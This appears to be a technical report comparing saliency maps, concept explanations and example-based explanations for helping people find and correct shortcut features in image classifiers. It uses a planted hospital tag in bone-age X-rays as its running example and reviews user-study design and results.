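# Which Kind of Explanation Best Helps People Correct Image Classifiers

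## The three kinds of explanation and the steps of a correction

An image classifier is a program that sorts pictures into a fixed list of classes. It learns from training images that people have labelled, and what it learns is stored as a very large set of numerical weights that nobody can read directly. A person who wants to correct the model therefore needs an explanation of how it reaches its outputs. Researchers offer three main kinds of explanation. A saliency map is a heatmap over an image showing which pixels or regions most affected the output. A concept explanation describes a prediction in terms of named features that a person recognises, such as a bone spur. An example-based explanation shows other images, such as the training images on which the prediction most depends. The choice among them matters for correction because each kind allows a person to give different feedback.

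Radiologists judge a child's bone age, or how mature the skeleton is, from an X-ray of the hand, and classifiers can learn to do the same. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, trained classifiers to sort hand X-rays into five classes, from infancy to post-puberty. To see whether people could discover a planted fault, they first pasted a hospital tag, the letters "MGH", onto the training images of the pre-puberty class. The resulting models learned to associate the tag with that class. To test this, the researchers pasted the tag onto X-rays that a model had placed in other classes and counted how many it then classified as pre-puberty. They considered a model faulty only if more than 85 per cent switched.

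The tag is a shortcut, which is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but has no real connection with the task. Many papers call this a "spurious signal". The tag and a finger joint both predict the label, so nothing in the training data identifies the tag as worse evidence. Recognizing the shortcut takes someone who knows that a hospital's initials have no bearing on how bones grow.

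Because of the shortcut, the classifier wrongly labels a tagged X-ray of a toddler's hand as pre-puberty. It labels a tagged X-ray from the pre-puberty class correctly, but it relies on the tag to do so, and an accuracy score still counts this as a success.

### Overruling a prediction and changing the model

A radiologist can overrule the model on the toddler's X-ray by entering the right class herself or, if the model allows it, by correcting an intermediate value and letting the model recompute its answer. This corrects the answer for that child but leaves the weights unchanged, so the model will make the same mistake on the next tagged toddler.

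Changing the model so that it ignores the tag on every image takes longer. Somebody has to notice a fault, identify it, give feedback in a form that the training procedure can use, update the model, and check the result. Any of these steps can fail even if the others succeed. Noticing the fault is hard because a shortcut produces so many correct predictions. Identifying it requires narrowing "something in the corner" to "the hospital tag", and a person who blames the edge of the film instead will give feedback that leaves the model relying on the tag. The update is usually a round of retraining with extra images or an extra penalty, though some methods edit a few weights directly. Checking the result requires a shifted test set, in which the shortcut no longer goes with the label. On ordinary test images the tag still predicts pre-puberty, so a model that has stopped using it may even score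 lower.

The idea that people might correct a model by correcting its explanations comes from work on text. In *Explanatory Debugging*, Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2010) treated the rules that a system learns from its user as a program that the user should be able to debug. Their 2015 paper, *Principles of Explanatory Debugging to personalize interactive machine learning*, set out principles for doing so and tested a prototype, EluciDebug, which sorted email. According to an overview by Teso, Stammer and colleagues (2022), *Leveraging Explanations in Interactive Machine Learning*, EluciDebug showed the words that pushed a message towards "work" or "personal", with their weights, which the user could raise or lower. Participants' understanding of the system rose by 52 per cent, and they corrected its mistakes up to twice as efficiently as people using a conventional learning system. Some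 of the principles are in tension, since an explanation should leave out nothing important but also not overwhelm the reader. Others require the system to always honour the user's feedback, show its effects and make changes easy to undo.

Teso and Kersting extended the idea to classifiers of any type in *Why Should I Trust Interactive Learners?* (2018) and *Explanatory Interactive Machine Learning* (2019), calling it explanatory interactive learning. In their procedure, CAIPI, the program picks an unlabelled item that is likely to be informative, predicts its label and displays an explanation. If both are right, the person does nothing. If the label is wrong, she supplies the right one. If the label is right but the explanation is wrong, ordinary labelling would give her nothing to correct, but in CAIPI she marks the parts wrongly shown as relevant. CAIPI then makes copies of the item with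 those parts randomised and the label unchanged, adds them to the training set and refits the model. For the bone-age classifier, the copies would be pre-puberty hands with noise where the tag used to be. Schramowski, Stammer and colleagues (2020), in *Making deep neural networks right for the right scientific reasons*, applied the same loop to deep networks in plant research, with a scientist revising the model through its explanations.

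EluciDebug's explanations consisted of words, which the model used as inputs and the user could read. Image classifiers lack this advantage because their inputs are pixels, and a single pixel means nothing to a radiologist. Explanations of image classifiers can use regions, concepts or example images instead.

### Saliency maps

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, start from a classifier simple enough to read. If the score for a class were a weighted sum of the pixel values, the size of each pixel's weight would be its importance. A deep network's score is nothing like a weighted sum overall, but in the close neighbourhood of one image it behaves approximately like one, and the weights of that approximation are the derivatives of the score with respect to the pixels. This gives the input-gradient map:

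$$M_{ij} = \left| \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial I_{ij}} \right|$$

Here $S_c$ is the score for class $c$, $I_{ij}$ is the pixel in row $i$ and column $j$, and the derivative is taken at the image in question. For a colour image, the map keeps the largest value across the colour channels. A pixel is bright if changing it slightly would change the score a lot.

Grad-CAM (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) works at a coarser resolution. The last convolutional layer of a network produces a stack of small grids, each of which responds to some visual pattern and records roughly where it occurs in the image. Grad-CAM weights each grid by the derivative of the class score, averaged over the grid's cells. It then adds the weighted grids together and sets negative totals to zero, so that only evidence in favour of the class remains. The result is a blurry heatmap, 14 by 14 cells in some standard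 networks, which software stretches over the image.

For a tagged X-ray and the pre-puberty class, either map should be brightest over the letters "MGH". The person can paint over that patch and reply "not this region". But Adebayo and colleagues point out that she must first choose an image that has the tag and ask for the map of the class that the tag goes with. If the X-ray has no tag, the map can't highlight it, and at best she may notice that something about the map looks odd.

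The reply also marks an exact place without making clear what about that place matters. In an example from Teso and colleagues, a map highlights a red sports car, but the prediction might depend on there being a car, on its being a sports car, or on the colour red. A bright patch over the tag is similarly ambiguous, because the model may respond to the letters or to any bright object near the edge of the film. A painted region also applies to only one X-ray, so somebody has to paint again when the tag is in a different place on another.

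### Concept explanations

A concept can serve as a query to a model after training or as part of the model's design before training.

The standard method for a finished model is TCAV, short for testing with concept activation vectors, from Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*. The analyst collects images that show the concept, say X-rays with hospital tags, and a second set of random images. She runs both sets through the network and records the activations, the internal numbers that the network computes at some layer. A simple linear classifier then learns to tell the two sets of activations apart, and the direction perpendicular to its dividing boundary serves as the direction of the concept, $v_C$. For each image of the class under study, the method works out whether a small step in that direction would raise the class score. The TCAV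 score is the share of the images for which it would:

$$\text{TCAV} = \frac{|\{x \in X_k : \nabla h_k(f_l(x)) \cdot v_C > 0\}|}{|X_k|}$$

$X_k$ is the set of images of class $k$, $f_l(x)$ is the activations of image $x$ at layer $l$, and $h_k$ is the rest of the network, which turns activations into the score for class $k$. If a step towards "hospital tag" raises the pre-puberty score on 190 of 200 pre-puberty X-rays, the TCAV score is 0.95. The TCAV score measures how consistently the concept raises the class score, not by how much. Since even a random set of images defines some direction, Kim and colleagues repeat the procedure, typically 500 times with fresh random images, and accept a concept only if its scores differ reliably from 0.5.

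For the bone-age classifier, the display would be a bar chart for the pre-puberty class, with one bar for each concept tested. Adebayo and colleagues used the places a radiologist inspects (three sets of finger joints, the radius, the ulna and the wrist) and added the planted shortcuts. A tall bar over "hospital tag" identifies the fault directly, which no heatmap does, and the reply "not this concept" applies wherever a tag appears. But the bar exists only because someone thought of tags and collected images of them. The chart also describes the class as a whole, so it doesn't explain why the classifier labeled a particular toddler pre-puberty.

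A concept bottleneck model, by contrast, has its concepts built in. In the design of Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), *Concept Bottleneck Models*, the label is

$$\hat{y} = f(g(x))$$

where $g$ turns the image $x$ into a list of concept values and $f$ computes the label from that list alone. Their model for knee arthritis predicts ten clinical concepts, among them bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space, and grades the severity from those. Because the image reaches the label only through the list, a radiologist who sees that a supposed bone spur is an artefact of the X-ray can change that one value, and $f$ recomputes the grade. Such a change is an intervention. It overrules a single prediction and leaves $f$ and $g$ as they were. Changing the model itself means altering the weight that $f$ gives to a concept or retraining $g$ to recognise the concept properly, and Teso and colleagues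 treat these as separate repairs for separate faults.

A bottleneck can hide the influence of the hospital tag. Suppose a bone-age bottleneck has concepts for growth plates and joints but none for tags. Because $g$ still receives the whole image, it may learn to overestimate the maturity of a toddler's growth plates whenever the tag is present. The radiologist would correct the wrong value without learning what caused it. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) describes a related problem. When $f$ and $g$ are trained together, the predicted concept values can carry information about the label beyond whether each concept is present. The same paper describes bottlenecks that need no human annotation. A language model proposes the concepts and CLIP, a model that matches images with text, supplies their values, so the values are only as reliable as CLIP.

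### Examples and prototypes

Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, ask what would have happened to a prediction if a given training image had been absent. One could find out by retraining the model without it, but doing so for each of thousands of images is hopelessly slow. Influence functions, a technique from statistics, approximate the answer without retraining. The influence of training image $z$ on the loss at test image $z_{\text{test}}$, where the loss is a number measuring how wrong the model is, comes to

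$$\mathcal{I}(z, z_{\text{test}}) = -\nabla_\theta L(z_{\text{test}})^\top H^{-1} \nabla_\theta L(z)$$

The formula is easiest to read from right to left. The gradient $\nabla_\theta L(z)$ measures how the loss on the training image $z$ changes with the model's weights $\theta$. $H$, the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss, accounts for how much the rest of the training data limits the shift in the weights that $z$ would cause. The gradient on the left converts that shift into a change in the loss on the test image. A positive value means giving $z$ more weight in training would make the model do worse on the test image, and a negative value means it would help. Removing $z$ from a training set of $n$ images changes the test loss by about $-\mathcal{I}/n$.

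A training image's influence on a prediction is different from its resemblance to the image being classified. Koh and Liang show a training image of a handwritten 7 that made their model less sure that another 7 was a 7. A search for similar-looking images would miss this effect. The derivation of their influence estimate assumes a simpler kind of model than a deep network, and estimates for deep networks can be inaccurate. Adebayo and colleagues computed influence on a linear model that they had trained to imitate their deep network.

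For the tagged toddler, the most harmful training images should be tagged hands from the pre-puberty class. The person sees a row of X-rays and has to spot what they have in common. Her natural reply is "this image is mislabelled" or "this image is misleading", and the difference matters because every one of those hands has the correct label, so relabelling them would damage the training data. They mislead the model as a group, and the person can fix this by dropping some of them or adding tagged hands of other ages. Relabelling is suitable when a label is wrong, as in Teso and colleagues' example of a model that takes a husky for a wolf because of a mislabelled training image.

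A counterfactual image, which changes the input as little as possible to get a different prediction, would make the comparison more direct. It might show the same toddler's hand with the tag erased and the prediction changed to infancy. The person's correction would be that erasing a tag should not change the prediction.

Prototype networks build the comparison into the classifier. ProtoPNet, from Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *This Looks Like That*, divides the network's internal representation of an image into a grid of patches, seven by seven in their work on birds, and compares each patch with a stock of learned prototypes, ten per class. The similarity score for prototype $p_j$ is the best match anywhere in the image:

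$$s_j = \max_{\tilde{z}} \, \log \frac{\lVert \tilde{z} - p_j \rVert^2 + 1}{\lVert \tilde{z} - p_j \rVert^2 + \epsilon}$$

where $\tilde{z}$ runs over the patches and $\epsilon$ is a small constant that keeps the score finite. The score is close to zero for a distant patch and climbs steeply as the distance shrinks. In the authors' example, a photograph of a clay-coloured sparrow scores 3.954 against the head of a clay-coloured sparrow and 1.447 against the head of a Brewer's sparrow. With $\epsilon$ negligible, those are squared distances of about 0.02 and 0.31. A weighted sum of all the scores gives the score for each class. During training, the procedure replaces each prototype with the nearest patch from a real training image of its class, so there is always an actual picture to show.

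In a bone-age ProtoPNet, one pre-puberty prototype would probably be a patch of film with the tag "MGH" on it, and every hand image with that tag would match it closely. The person can reply that this prototype makes no sense and ask for its removal. Donnelly, McTavish and colleagues (2025) set out to handle this kind of feedback quickly in *Rashomon Sets for Prototypical-Part Networks*. *This looks like what?* (2025), a survey of these networks, explains that researchers regard them as interpretable by design because the decision rests on the prototypes alone, through a simple linear layer. The person must still judge what a patch stands for, and Donnelly and colleagues note that the model may treat two patches as similar when they have no meaningful relation.

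Prototypes are hard to classify. Teso and colleagues treat them as concepts, while Bodria, Giannotti and colleagues (2021), in *Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation Methods for Black Box Models*, give them a separate category alongside saliency maps, concept attribution and counterfactuals. TCAV is also hard to classify, because a set of example images defines each of its concepts. This report classifies explanations by what the person sees when she responds. She sees a prototype as an unnamed part of an image, so it counts as example-based, as does a counterfactual image. A TCAV score comes with a name that somebody chose in advance, so it counts as a concept explanation.

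## How to test whether an explanation helps people correct a model

Nobody knows for certain what a hospital's own classifier relies on, so nobody can judge whether a person has identified its faults correctly. Experimenters therefore build a known fault into a model. They confirm that the model has the fault, give different explanations to different groups of people, and measure how close each group comes to correcting the model.

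### Planting the fault and checking that the model has it

Besides the hospital tag, Adebayo and colleagues planted vertical stripes and a background blur in their models as shortcuts. They classify the tag and stripes as visible and the blur as non-visible. Their saliency maps revealed the blur less reliably, so a test that used only tags would make saliency maps look better than they are.

Adding a shortcut to the training images does not guarantee that the model will use it. The share of X-rays that switched class when Adebayo and colleagues pasted on the tag is an example of what they call the spurious score:

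$$\text{SC}_{c,j}(f) = P\big[\,f(x \oplus c) = j \;\big|\; f(x) \neq j\,\big]$$

Here $f(x)$ is the class the model assigns to an image $x$ without the shortcut, $x \oplus c$ is the same image with shortcut $c$ added, and $j$ is the class that the shortcut appeared with in training.

Suppose a team has 1,000 untagged hand X-rays and the model classifies 200 of them as pre-puberty. The team excludes those 200 because they cannot switch to pre-puberty. It pastes the tag onto the other 800, and the model now classifies 736 of them as pre-puberty. The spurious score is 736/800, or 0.92. This is above the threshold of 0.85, so the model counts as faulty. A second model, trained on untagged images, switches only 48 of 800, a score of 0.06. It counts as normal if its scores for every other class, and for the stripes and the blur, are also below 0.1. A third model with a score of 0.40 is neither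 faulty nor normal, so the team leaves it out.

Leaving out intermediate cases makes the contrast clear, but participants then see only extreme ones. A bone-age classifier that changed its prediction on 40 per cent of tagged X-rays would do a lot of harm in a hospital, and these experiments give no direct evidence of how easily people would notice the problem.

The score counts only switches into one class because an irrelevant change, such as a different background, can also flip predictions that were already close. In *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?*, Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues (2022) generated pictures of two abstract animals that differ in the position of their legs, and made the animals' colour and the shape of their blocks correlate with the class. They then changed one attribute at a time. Changing the colour flipped 7.1 per cent of the model's predictions, changing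 the block shape flipped 3.9 per cent, and changing the background, which had no connection with the class, flipped 2.6 per cent. By number of flips alone, the background looks almost as important as the block shape, but it had almost no consistent effect on the direction in which the model's score moved. Changes of background accounted for less than 1 per cent of the variation in that movement, compared with 75 per cent for colour and 31 per cent for block shape.

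### Choosing what to measure

Researchers have measured the success of an explanation in at least six ways, some of which test much less directly than others whether it helps people correct a model. The table starts with the least direct.

| Outcome measure | The bone-age case | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Liking | The radiologist rates the explanation as helpful or the model as trustworthy | She may like an explanation and miss the tag |
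| Predicting the output | She guesses which class the model will choose for a new X-ray | She may guess well for the wrong reason |
| Spotting errors | She flags the tagged toddler as wrongly classified | She may not know the cause, and the tag also produces correct answers |
| Naming the fault | She writes "it uses the hospital tag" | Most training procedures cannot use a sentence |
| Accuracy of the feedback | She paints over a region, and the team compares it with the tag's true position | The update may leave the model relying on the tag |
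| Updated model's accuracy on a shifted test set | The team retrains the model and tests it on X-rays where the tag no longer goes with the class | The shift in the test may differ from the one in the next hospital |

In several experiments, the measures in the upper rows of the table have given different results from those in the lower rows. In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) showed people photographs of meals with advice from a simulated AI on whether the fat content exceeded a given percentage. One explanation showed four similar meals and resembled an example-based explanation. The other listed the ingredients the AI had recognised and resembled a concept explanation. Participants who had to predict the AI's answer preferred the similar meals and trusted them more. Other participants did the realistic task of judging the fat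 content themselves. They preferred the ingredient list but were better at catching the AI's mistakes with the similar meals, so a researcher who asked them only for preferences would have chosen the wrong explanation.

Asking participants whether a model is fit for use is hardly more reliable. Sixt and colleagues dropped that question after their pilot studies because participants approved models even when they knew the models were biased. Adebayo and colleagues used it with a five-point scale from "definitely not" to "definitely". A participant who noticed the tag but thought it harmless would get the same score as one who never saw it, and the researchers would need the written reasons to tell them apart.

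People can also predict a classifier's decisions without being able to name the pattern behind them. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked people to predict the decisions of a simulated classifier from highlighted curves. Among those who saw entirely correct explanations, 23 predicted at least 80 per cent of the decisions. Of these 23, 12 named the correct pattern, nine named something else and two reported no pattern. Some may have understood more than they could put into words, but a person who has to tell a training procedure what to ignore needs to identify the pattern correctly.

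The last row of the table matters because a model can learn to produce a better-looking explanation while still using the shortcut. Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, found this when they trained models directly on where their saliency maps should fall. The images show ten classes of clothing. Each class has its own shortcut, such as a coloured square in the corner, which matches the label in up to 95 per cent of the training images. In the shifted test set, they assign shortcuts at random, so a shortcut matches the label only one time in ten.

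### Foreground preference

Accuracy on a shifted test set can rise for reasons other than a smaller reliance on the shortcut, for instance because the model has become better at the task overall. Dembinsky and colleagues therefore add a measure that they call foreground preference:

$$\Phi = A_{\text{object}} - A_{\text{shortcut}}$$

$A_{\text{object}}$ is the model's accuracy on images that show only the object, with the rest of the image filled with the dataset's average colour. $A_{\text{shortcut}}$ is its accuracy on images that show only the shortcut, with the same fill. The shortcut always matches the label in these images, so a model that relied only on the shortcut could score 100 per cent. $\Phi$ is positive when the model does better with the object alone and negative when it does better with the shortcut alone.

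Suppose, for example, that each of the five bone-age classes came from a different hospital with its own tag. Guessing would be right 20 per cent of the time. Before the correction, the model correctly classifies 55 per cent of the hands without tags and 90 per cent of the tags without hands, so $\Phi$ is −35 points. After a successful correction, it might get 72 per cent of the hands and 30 per cent of the tags right, making $\Phi$ +42. But suppose another method leaves the model with 40 per cent on hands and 22 per cent on tags. $\Phi$ rises 53 points to +18, although the model has become worse at reading hands. Dembinsky and colleagues found cases like this, where both accuracies fell, so they interpret $\Phi$ alongside the two accuracies.

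The measure works best for shortcuts that occupy their own part of the image. A colour cast over the whole X-ray is much harder to separate from the hand.

### The comparison groups

People learn about a model just by watching it work. In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (2021), Colin, Fel and colleagues had participants predict how a classifier would sort photographs of leaves. Those who received no explanation improved from 70 to 79 per cent over three rounds. Without such a group, researchers would credit that improvement to the explanation. Baer and colleagues gave every participant an explanation, though the quality varied, and they acknowledge that they therefore cannot tell whether their worst explanations were merely useless or drew people's attention away from the right place.

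An explanation might also help just because it gives people something to look at. Colin and colleagues tested this with a placebo, a heatmap of the visually striking parts of the photograph, computed without the classifier. On a task with wolves and huskies, people who saw the placebo did slightly worse than people who saw no explanation.

A plain display of inputs and outputs is a tougher comparison. Participants who see one image and one prediction at a time get a poor view of any model, so an elaborate method can do better than that without being worth the extra effort. Sixt and colleagues arranged 50 images in a grid with five columns, ordered by the model's prediction from "very certain" of one animal through "unsure" to "very certain" of the other. Anyone with access to a model can make such a grid in minutes. The grid was about as useful as counterfactual images and far more useful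 than automatically discovered concepts. Against a weaker baseline, the counterfactual images might have seemed successful.

When no explanation helps, the problem may be the task. Experimenters can check this by including a perfect explanation, which they create from their knowledge of the planted fault, to see whether people can succeed with it. In the study by Baer and colleagues, only 23 of the 51 people given perfect explanations predicted with at least 80 per cent accuracy. If a real saliency method had produced that result and the researchers had no perfect explanation to compare it with, they would probably have blamed the method.

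### Random feedback

The controls so far concern what people see. The feedback they give the model also needs a control, and the best argument for one comes from visual question answering, where a model answers written questions about a picture. Such models often ignore the picture and give the most common answer to that type of question. Two correction methods, HINT and SCR, train the model to depend more on the regions that people consider relevant. Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020), in *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*, tested both methods on a dataset whose common answers differ between training and test.

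| Feedback on regions | Accuracy with HINT (%) | Accuracy with SCR (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 40.1 | 40.1 |
| Regions that people marked as relevant | 48.2 | 49.1 |
| Irrelevant regions | 48.0 | 49.2 |
| Random regions, fixed during training | 48.1 | 49.1 |

The human feedback contributed nothing to the gain in accuracy. Shrestha and colleagues attribute the gain to a side effect of the extra penalty, which disturbs training enough for the model to unlearn the common answers and lowers its accuracy on the training set from 84 per cent to between 70 and 76. They then got 48.9 per cent by penalising every answer, right or wrong, on 1 per cent of the training data, without using any regions. Only the comparison with random regions revealed that the feedback was not the cause, since a shifted test set, the best of the six measures, could not reveal this by itself.

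Classifiers may or may not behave in the same way, but the control is easy to run. The team runs the same update with masks in random places and counts only the improvement over that result as the person's contribution.

### Time, secrecy and numbers

Different kinds of feedback take different amounts of work. If painting a region takes 30 seconds and striking out a concept takes 3, a radiologist with ten minutes can paint 20 regions or strike out 200 concepts. Comparing the two on the same 20 images would hide that difference, so a fair test gives every group the same amount of time and includes one group that does ordinary labelling. Sixt and colleagues partly equalized the effort by showing 50 images in every condition, after pilot studies showed how limited people's attention was.

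Participants also should not know what the fault is. A radiologist in a hospital is not told that the model might be using tags, and someone who is told only needs to confirm it. Adebayo and colleagues told one group about possible shortcuts and left the other uninformed. Researchers can easily give partial hints without noticing. Sixt and colleagues took care to use different biases in their tutorial videos from those in the study, but then asked participants about five attributes by name ("How relevant is…"). Judging a named attribute is much easier than thinking of colour unprompted.

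As for how many people to recruit, a standard approximation for comparing two groups is

$$n \approx \frac{2\,(z_\alpha + z_\beta)^2\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2}$$

where $n$ is the number of people per group, $\sigma$ is the spread (standard deviation) of their scores and $\delta$ is the smallest difference that the experiment should detect. For a one-sided test at the 5 per cent level with an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference, $(z_\alpha + z_\beta)^2$ is about 6.2. Baer and colleagues assumed a spread of 0.173 and planned for about 50 people per group, enough to detect a difference of 8.6 percentage points. The scores turned out to vary more than that. Their comparison between perfect and slightly degraded explanations gave a difference of 6.6 points, with a confidence interval from 14.8 points worse to 1.7 points better, which is no answer at all. With the spreads that they actually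 observed (0.237 and 0.179), the formula asks for about 125 people per group. Many studies in this field have 20 or 30.

Excluding participants can bias a comparison if some conditions lose more people than others. Sixt and colleagues had 80 completed responses in each condition and removed those whose written answers showed a serious misunderstanding. This removed 9 people from the plain grid condition, 18 from counterfactuals and 21 from concepts. If an explanation confuses people, removing the confused ones improves its average. Concepts still came last, so the conclusion stands, but the uneven exclusions could have changed the result of a closer comparison. Sixt and colleagues did register their hypotheses and main tests before collecting data, which keeps researchers from choosing the analysis that suits them.

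### Simulated users

Recruiting radiologists is expensive, so most research on correcting models uses simulated users instead. Because the experimenters know where the tag is, a program can produce a flawless mask for every X-ray. In *A Typology for Exploring the Mitigation of Shortcut Behavior*, Friedrich, Stammer and colleagues (2022) used such masks to compare six correction methods, measuring accuracy on test images without the shortcut. They also varied the quality of the feedback and reduced its amount, which makes the simulated user a little more like a tired person.

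Experiments of this kind test only the update, not the steps that lead to it. If a method fails with flawless masks for thousands of images, it is unlikely to work with 20 that a radiologist painted by hand. Success doesn't show whether she would notice the fault, identify the tag as the cause or have the patience to paint the masks. The explanation plays almost no part, since the program would give the same mask whatever the saliency map looked like.

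Another kind of simulation does use the explanation. In *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation*, Chen, Johnson and colleagues (2022) train a second model, the agent, to answer the same question as a participant, using the same information. If the agent cannot learn to answer it, the explanation probably lacks the necessary information. In one experiment, the question was whether somebody had replaced some of the ages in a table of personal data with the average age. The agent was right 100 per cent of the time with explanations from SHAP, which divides the credit for a prediction among the inputs. It was right 76 per cent of the time with LIME, which fits a simple model around each prediction, and 67 per cent with the predictions alone. Groups of 20 people scored 67 per cent with SHAP, 48 per cent with LIME and 41 per cent with the predictions alone.

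The simulation ranked the explanations correctly but was far off on how well people would perform. Chen and colleagues suggest using it to choose which explanations to test with people, and warn against treating the agent's score as a forecast of human performance. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022), a survey of user studies, also concludes that such simulations cannot yet replace people, because they leave out factors such as cognitive biases. *A Case Study on Designing Evaluations of ML Explanations* (2023) compares a simulation with an earlier study of real users in fraud detection, and in both, no explanation method did better than showing no explanation. This match is encouraging but weak support for simulations, because a simulation that never found any differences would also have matched the user study.

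The agent has a further limit as a test of correction because it is trained to detect a fault already identified, using labelled examples of models with and without it. The agent can measure whether a saliency map contains enough information to confirm that a model relies on a hospital tag, but it cannot simulate a person who has never thought of tags, and it lacks the radiologist's medical knowledge.

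### Whether automatic quality scores predict usefulness

Scoring the explanation without any user, real or simulated, takes even less effort. Most developers of saliency maps do this with a measure of faithfulness, also called fidelity or correctness, which is how closely the map matches what the model relies on. A common version, deletion, removes pixels in the map's order of importance and records how fast the class score drops. If a faulty bone-age classifier relies on the tag, a faithful map highlights the tag, so a high score does not show that the model works properly. Developers hope that people can do more with a faithful map.

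Colin and colleagues tested this on three tasks with 1,150 participants recruited online. In the first, a classifier told wolves from huskies by the background, and it misclassified half of the images shown, so knowing about dogs did not help. In the second, it sorted leaves from two plant families that a layperson cannot tell apart. The third used a standard classifier that often confuses kit foxes with red foxes. For each task, they compared six saliency methods with the placebo and with no explanation, with about 30 people per condition and nobody in more than one. In each of three rounds, participants studied five images with the classifier's predictions and the maps, then predicted its output on seven new images. The new images had no maps because a map can give the answer away.

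The utility score is the accuracy with which people predict the classifier's output after training with an explanation, divided by the accuracy of people who trained without one. In the wolf task, people who trained with Grad-CAM maps predicted the output correctly 82.5 per cent of the time on average, compared with 61.6 per cent for people who trained without maps, which gives a score of 1.34.

| Map | Wolves and huskies | Leaves | Foxes |
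|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Occlusion (covers patches in turn) | 1.22 | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| SmoothGrad (averages gradients over noisy copies) | 1.20 | 1.13 | 0.93 |
| Integrated Gradients (adds up gradients from a blank image) | 1.15 | 1.11 | 0.98 |
| Input gradient | 1.06 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| Gradient multiplied by input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Placebo | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |

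On the wolves, Grad-CAM, Occlusion and SmoothGrad were significantly better than no explanation. On the leaves, the input gradient, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients were, and on the foxes no method helped. Faithfulness scores did not predict these results. If anything, more faithful methods tended to be less useful, with some of the most faithful among the least useful, and the fox maps were no less faithful than the others. Explanations were more useful when the highlighted regions of the two classes looked more different. People can work out the model's rule from maps that highlight snow behind one animal and grass behind another. When the maps highlight the ears of two kinds of fox, people still don't know what about the ears matters, the same ambiguity as with the red sports car.

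Predicting a model's output is very different from correcting the model, although in the wolf example it is hard to predict well without noticing the background. The six methods also differ in many ways other than faithfulness. Grad-CAM's maps are smooth blobs and the input gradient's are scattered dots, so a less faithful map may have produced better results because it was easier to read.

To remove that second doubt, Baer and colleagues kept the look of the explanation constant and varied only its correctness. Their 200 participants saw curves instead of images, because people can use what they already know about dogs or leaves to classify images. Each curve was a random walk with a hidden peak or valley that determined its class. A heatmap over the curve highlighted where the peak or valley was. In the best condition, the heatmap covered the right stretch completely. In the others, the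 researchers shifted it sideways so that 85, 70 or 55 per cent of it still overlapped. After 20 practice curves with feedback, participants predicted the class of 20 more without feedback.

Participants were right 69.0 per cent of the time with perfect heatmaps, 62.5 per cent at 85 per cent overlap, 54.4 per cent at 70 per cent overlap and 52.5 per cent at 55 per cent overlap. Guessing would give 50 per cent. The drops in accuracy from perfect heatmaps to 70 and 55 per cent overlap were statistically clear, but there was no meaningful difference between 70 and 55. With perfect heatmaps, some people did very well and others hardly better than chance. The high scorers disappeared as the heatmaps got worse, and nobody scored above 75 per cent in the two worst conditions. Afterwards, 37 per cent of the people in the worst condition still agreed that they understood how the AI worked.

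So the correctness of an explanation does matter to people when it varies enough, which the comparison of ready-made methods could not show. The two studies are compatible if faithfulness scores can rule out a bad explanation but cannot rank the decent ones. It is uncertain how far the drop at 70 per cent carries over to images. A shifted heatmap on a jagged curve leads people to the wrong bump, but a slightly shifted one on an X-ray would probably still draw their attention to a tag in an otherwise empty corner.

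## Finding a fault that nobody has pointed out

In the wolf and curve experiments, every item contained whatever the classifier relied on, so participants only had to work out what it was. But a hospital tag may be missing from most of the X-rays a radiologist opens. If she already suspects tags, she can paste one onto an X-ray and see whether the prediction changes; otherwise, she has to get the idea from the explanation. Adebayo and colleagues designed their 2022 experiments around this difference between known and unknown faults, and compared saliency maps, concepts and training images on the same kinds of faulty model.

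### Saliency maps with and without the tag

For the tag, the stripes and the background blur, they compared the explanations of faulty models with those of normal models. They used three measures:

$$\text{known-signal detection} = S\big(E_F(x \oplus c),\; G\big)$$

$$\text{cause for concern} = S\big(E_F(x),\; E_N(x)\big)$$

$$\text{false alarm} = S\big(E_N(x \oplus c),\; E_F(x \oplus c)\big)$$

$E_F$ and $E_N$ are the explanations from a faulty and a normal model, and $G$ is an ideal map that highlights only the shortcut. $x \oplus c$ is the image $x$ with the shortcut added, and $S$ measures how similar two explanations are. A good method scores high on known-signal detection, because its map of a tagged X-ray should highlight the tag. It should score low on the other two measures. If the faulty model's maps of untagged X-rays look like a normal model's, they give users no reason to suspect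 a fault. If both models' maps look the same on tagged X-rays, a highlighted tag isn't evidence that a model is faulty.

For saliency maps, $S$ is the structural similarity index, a standard score for how alike two pictures look. Identical pictures score 1, and two unrelated photographs score below 0.005. Adebayo and colleagues treat 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and above 0.75 as high. The table gives the bone-age results. Guided backpropagation is a variant of the input gradient that discards negative values on the way back through the network.

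| Shortcut and measure | Input gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tag: known-signal detection | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Tag: cause for concern | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| Tag: false alarm | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| Blur: known-signal detection | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.13 |
| Blur: cause for concern | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.64 |
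| Blur: false alarm | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.51 |

When the tag is in the picture, all four methods highlight it reasonably well, and the results for the stripes were similar. None of the methods highlights the blur reasonably well, even though it is in the picture and the model relies on it.

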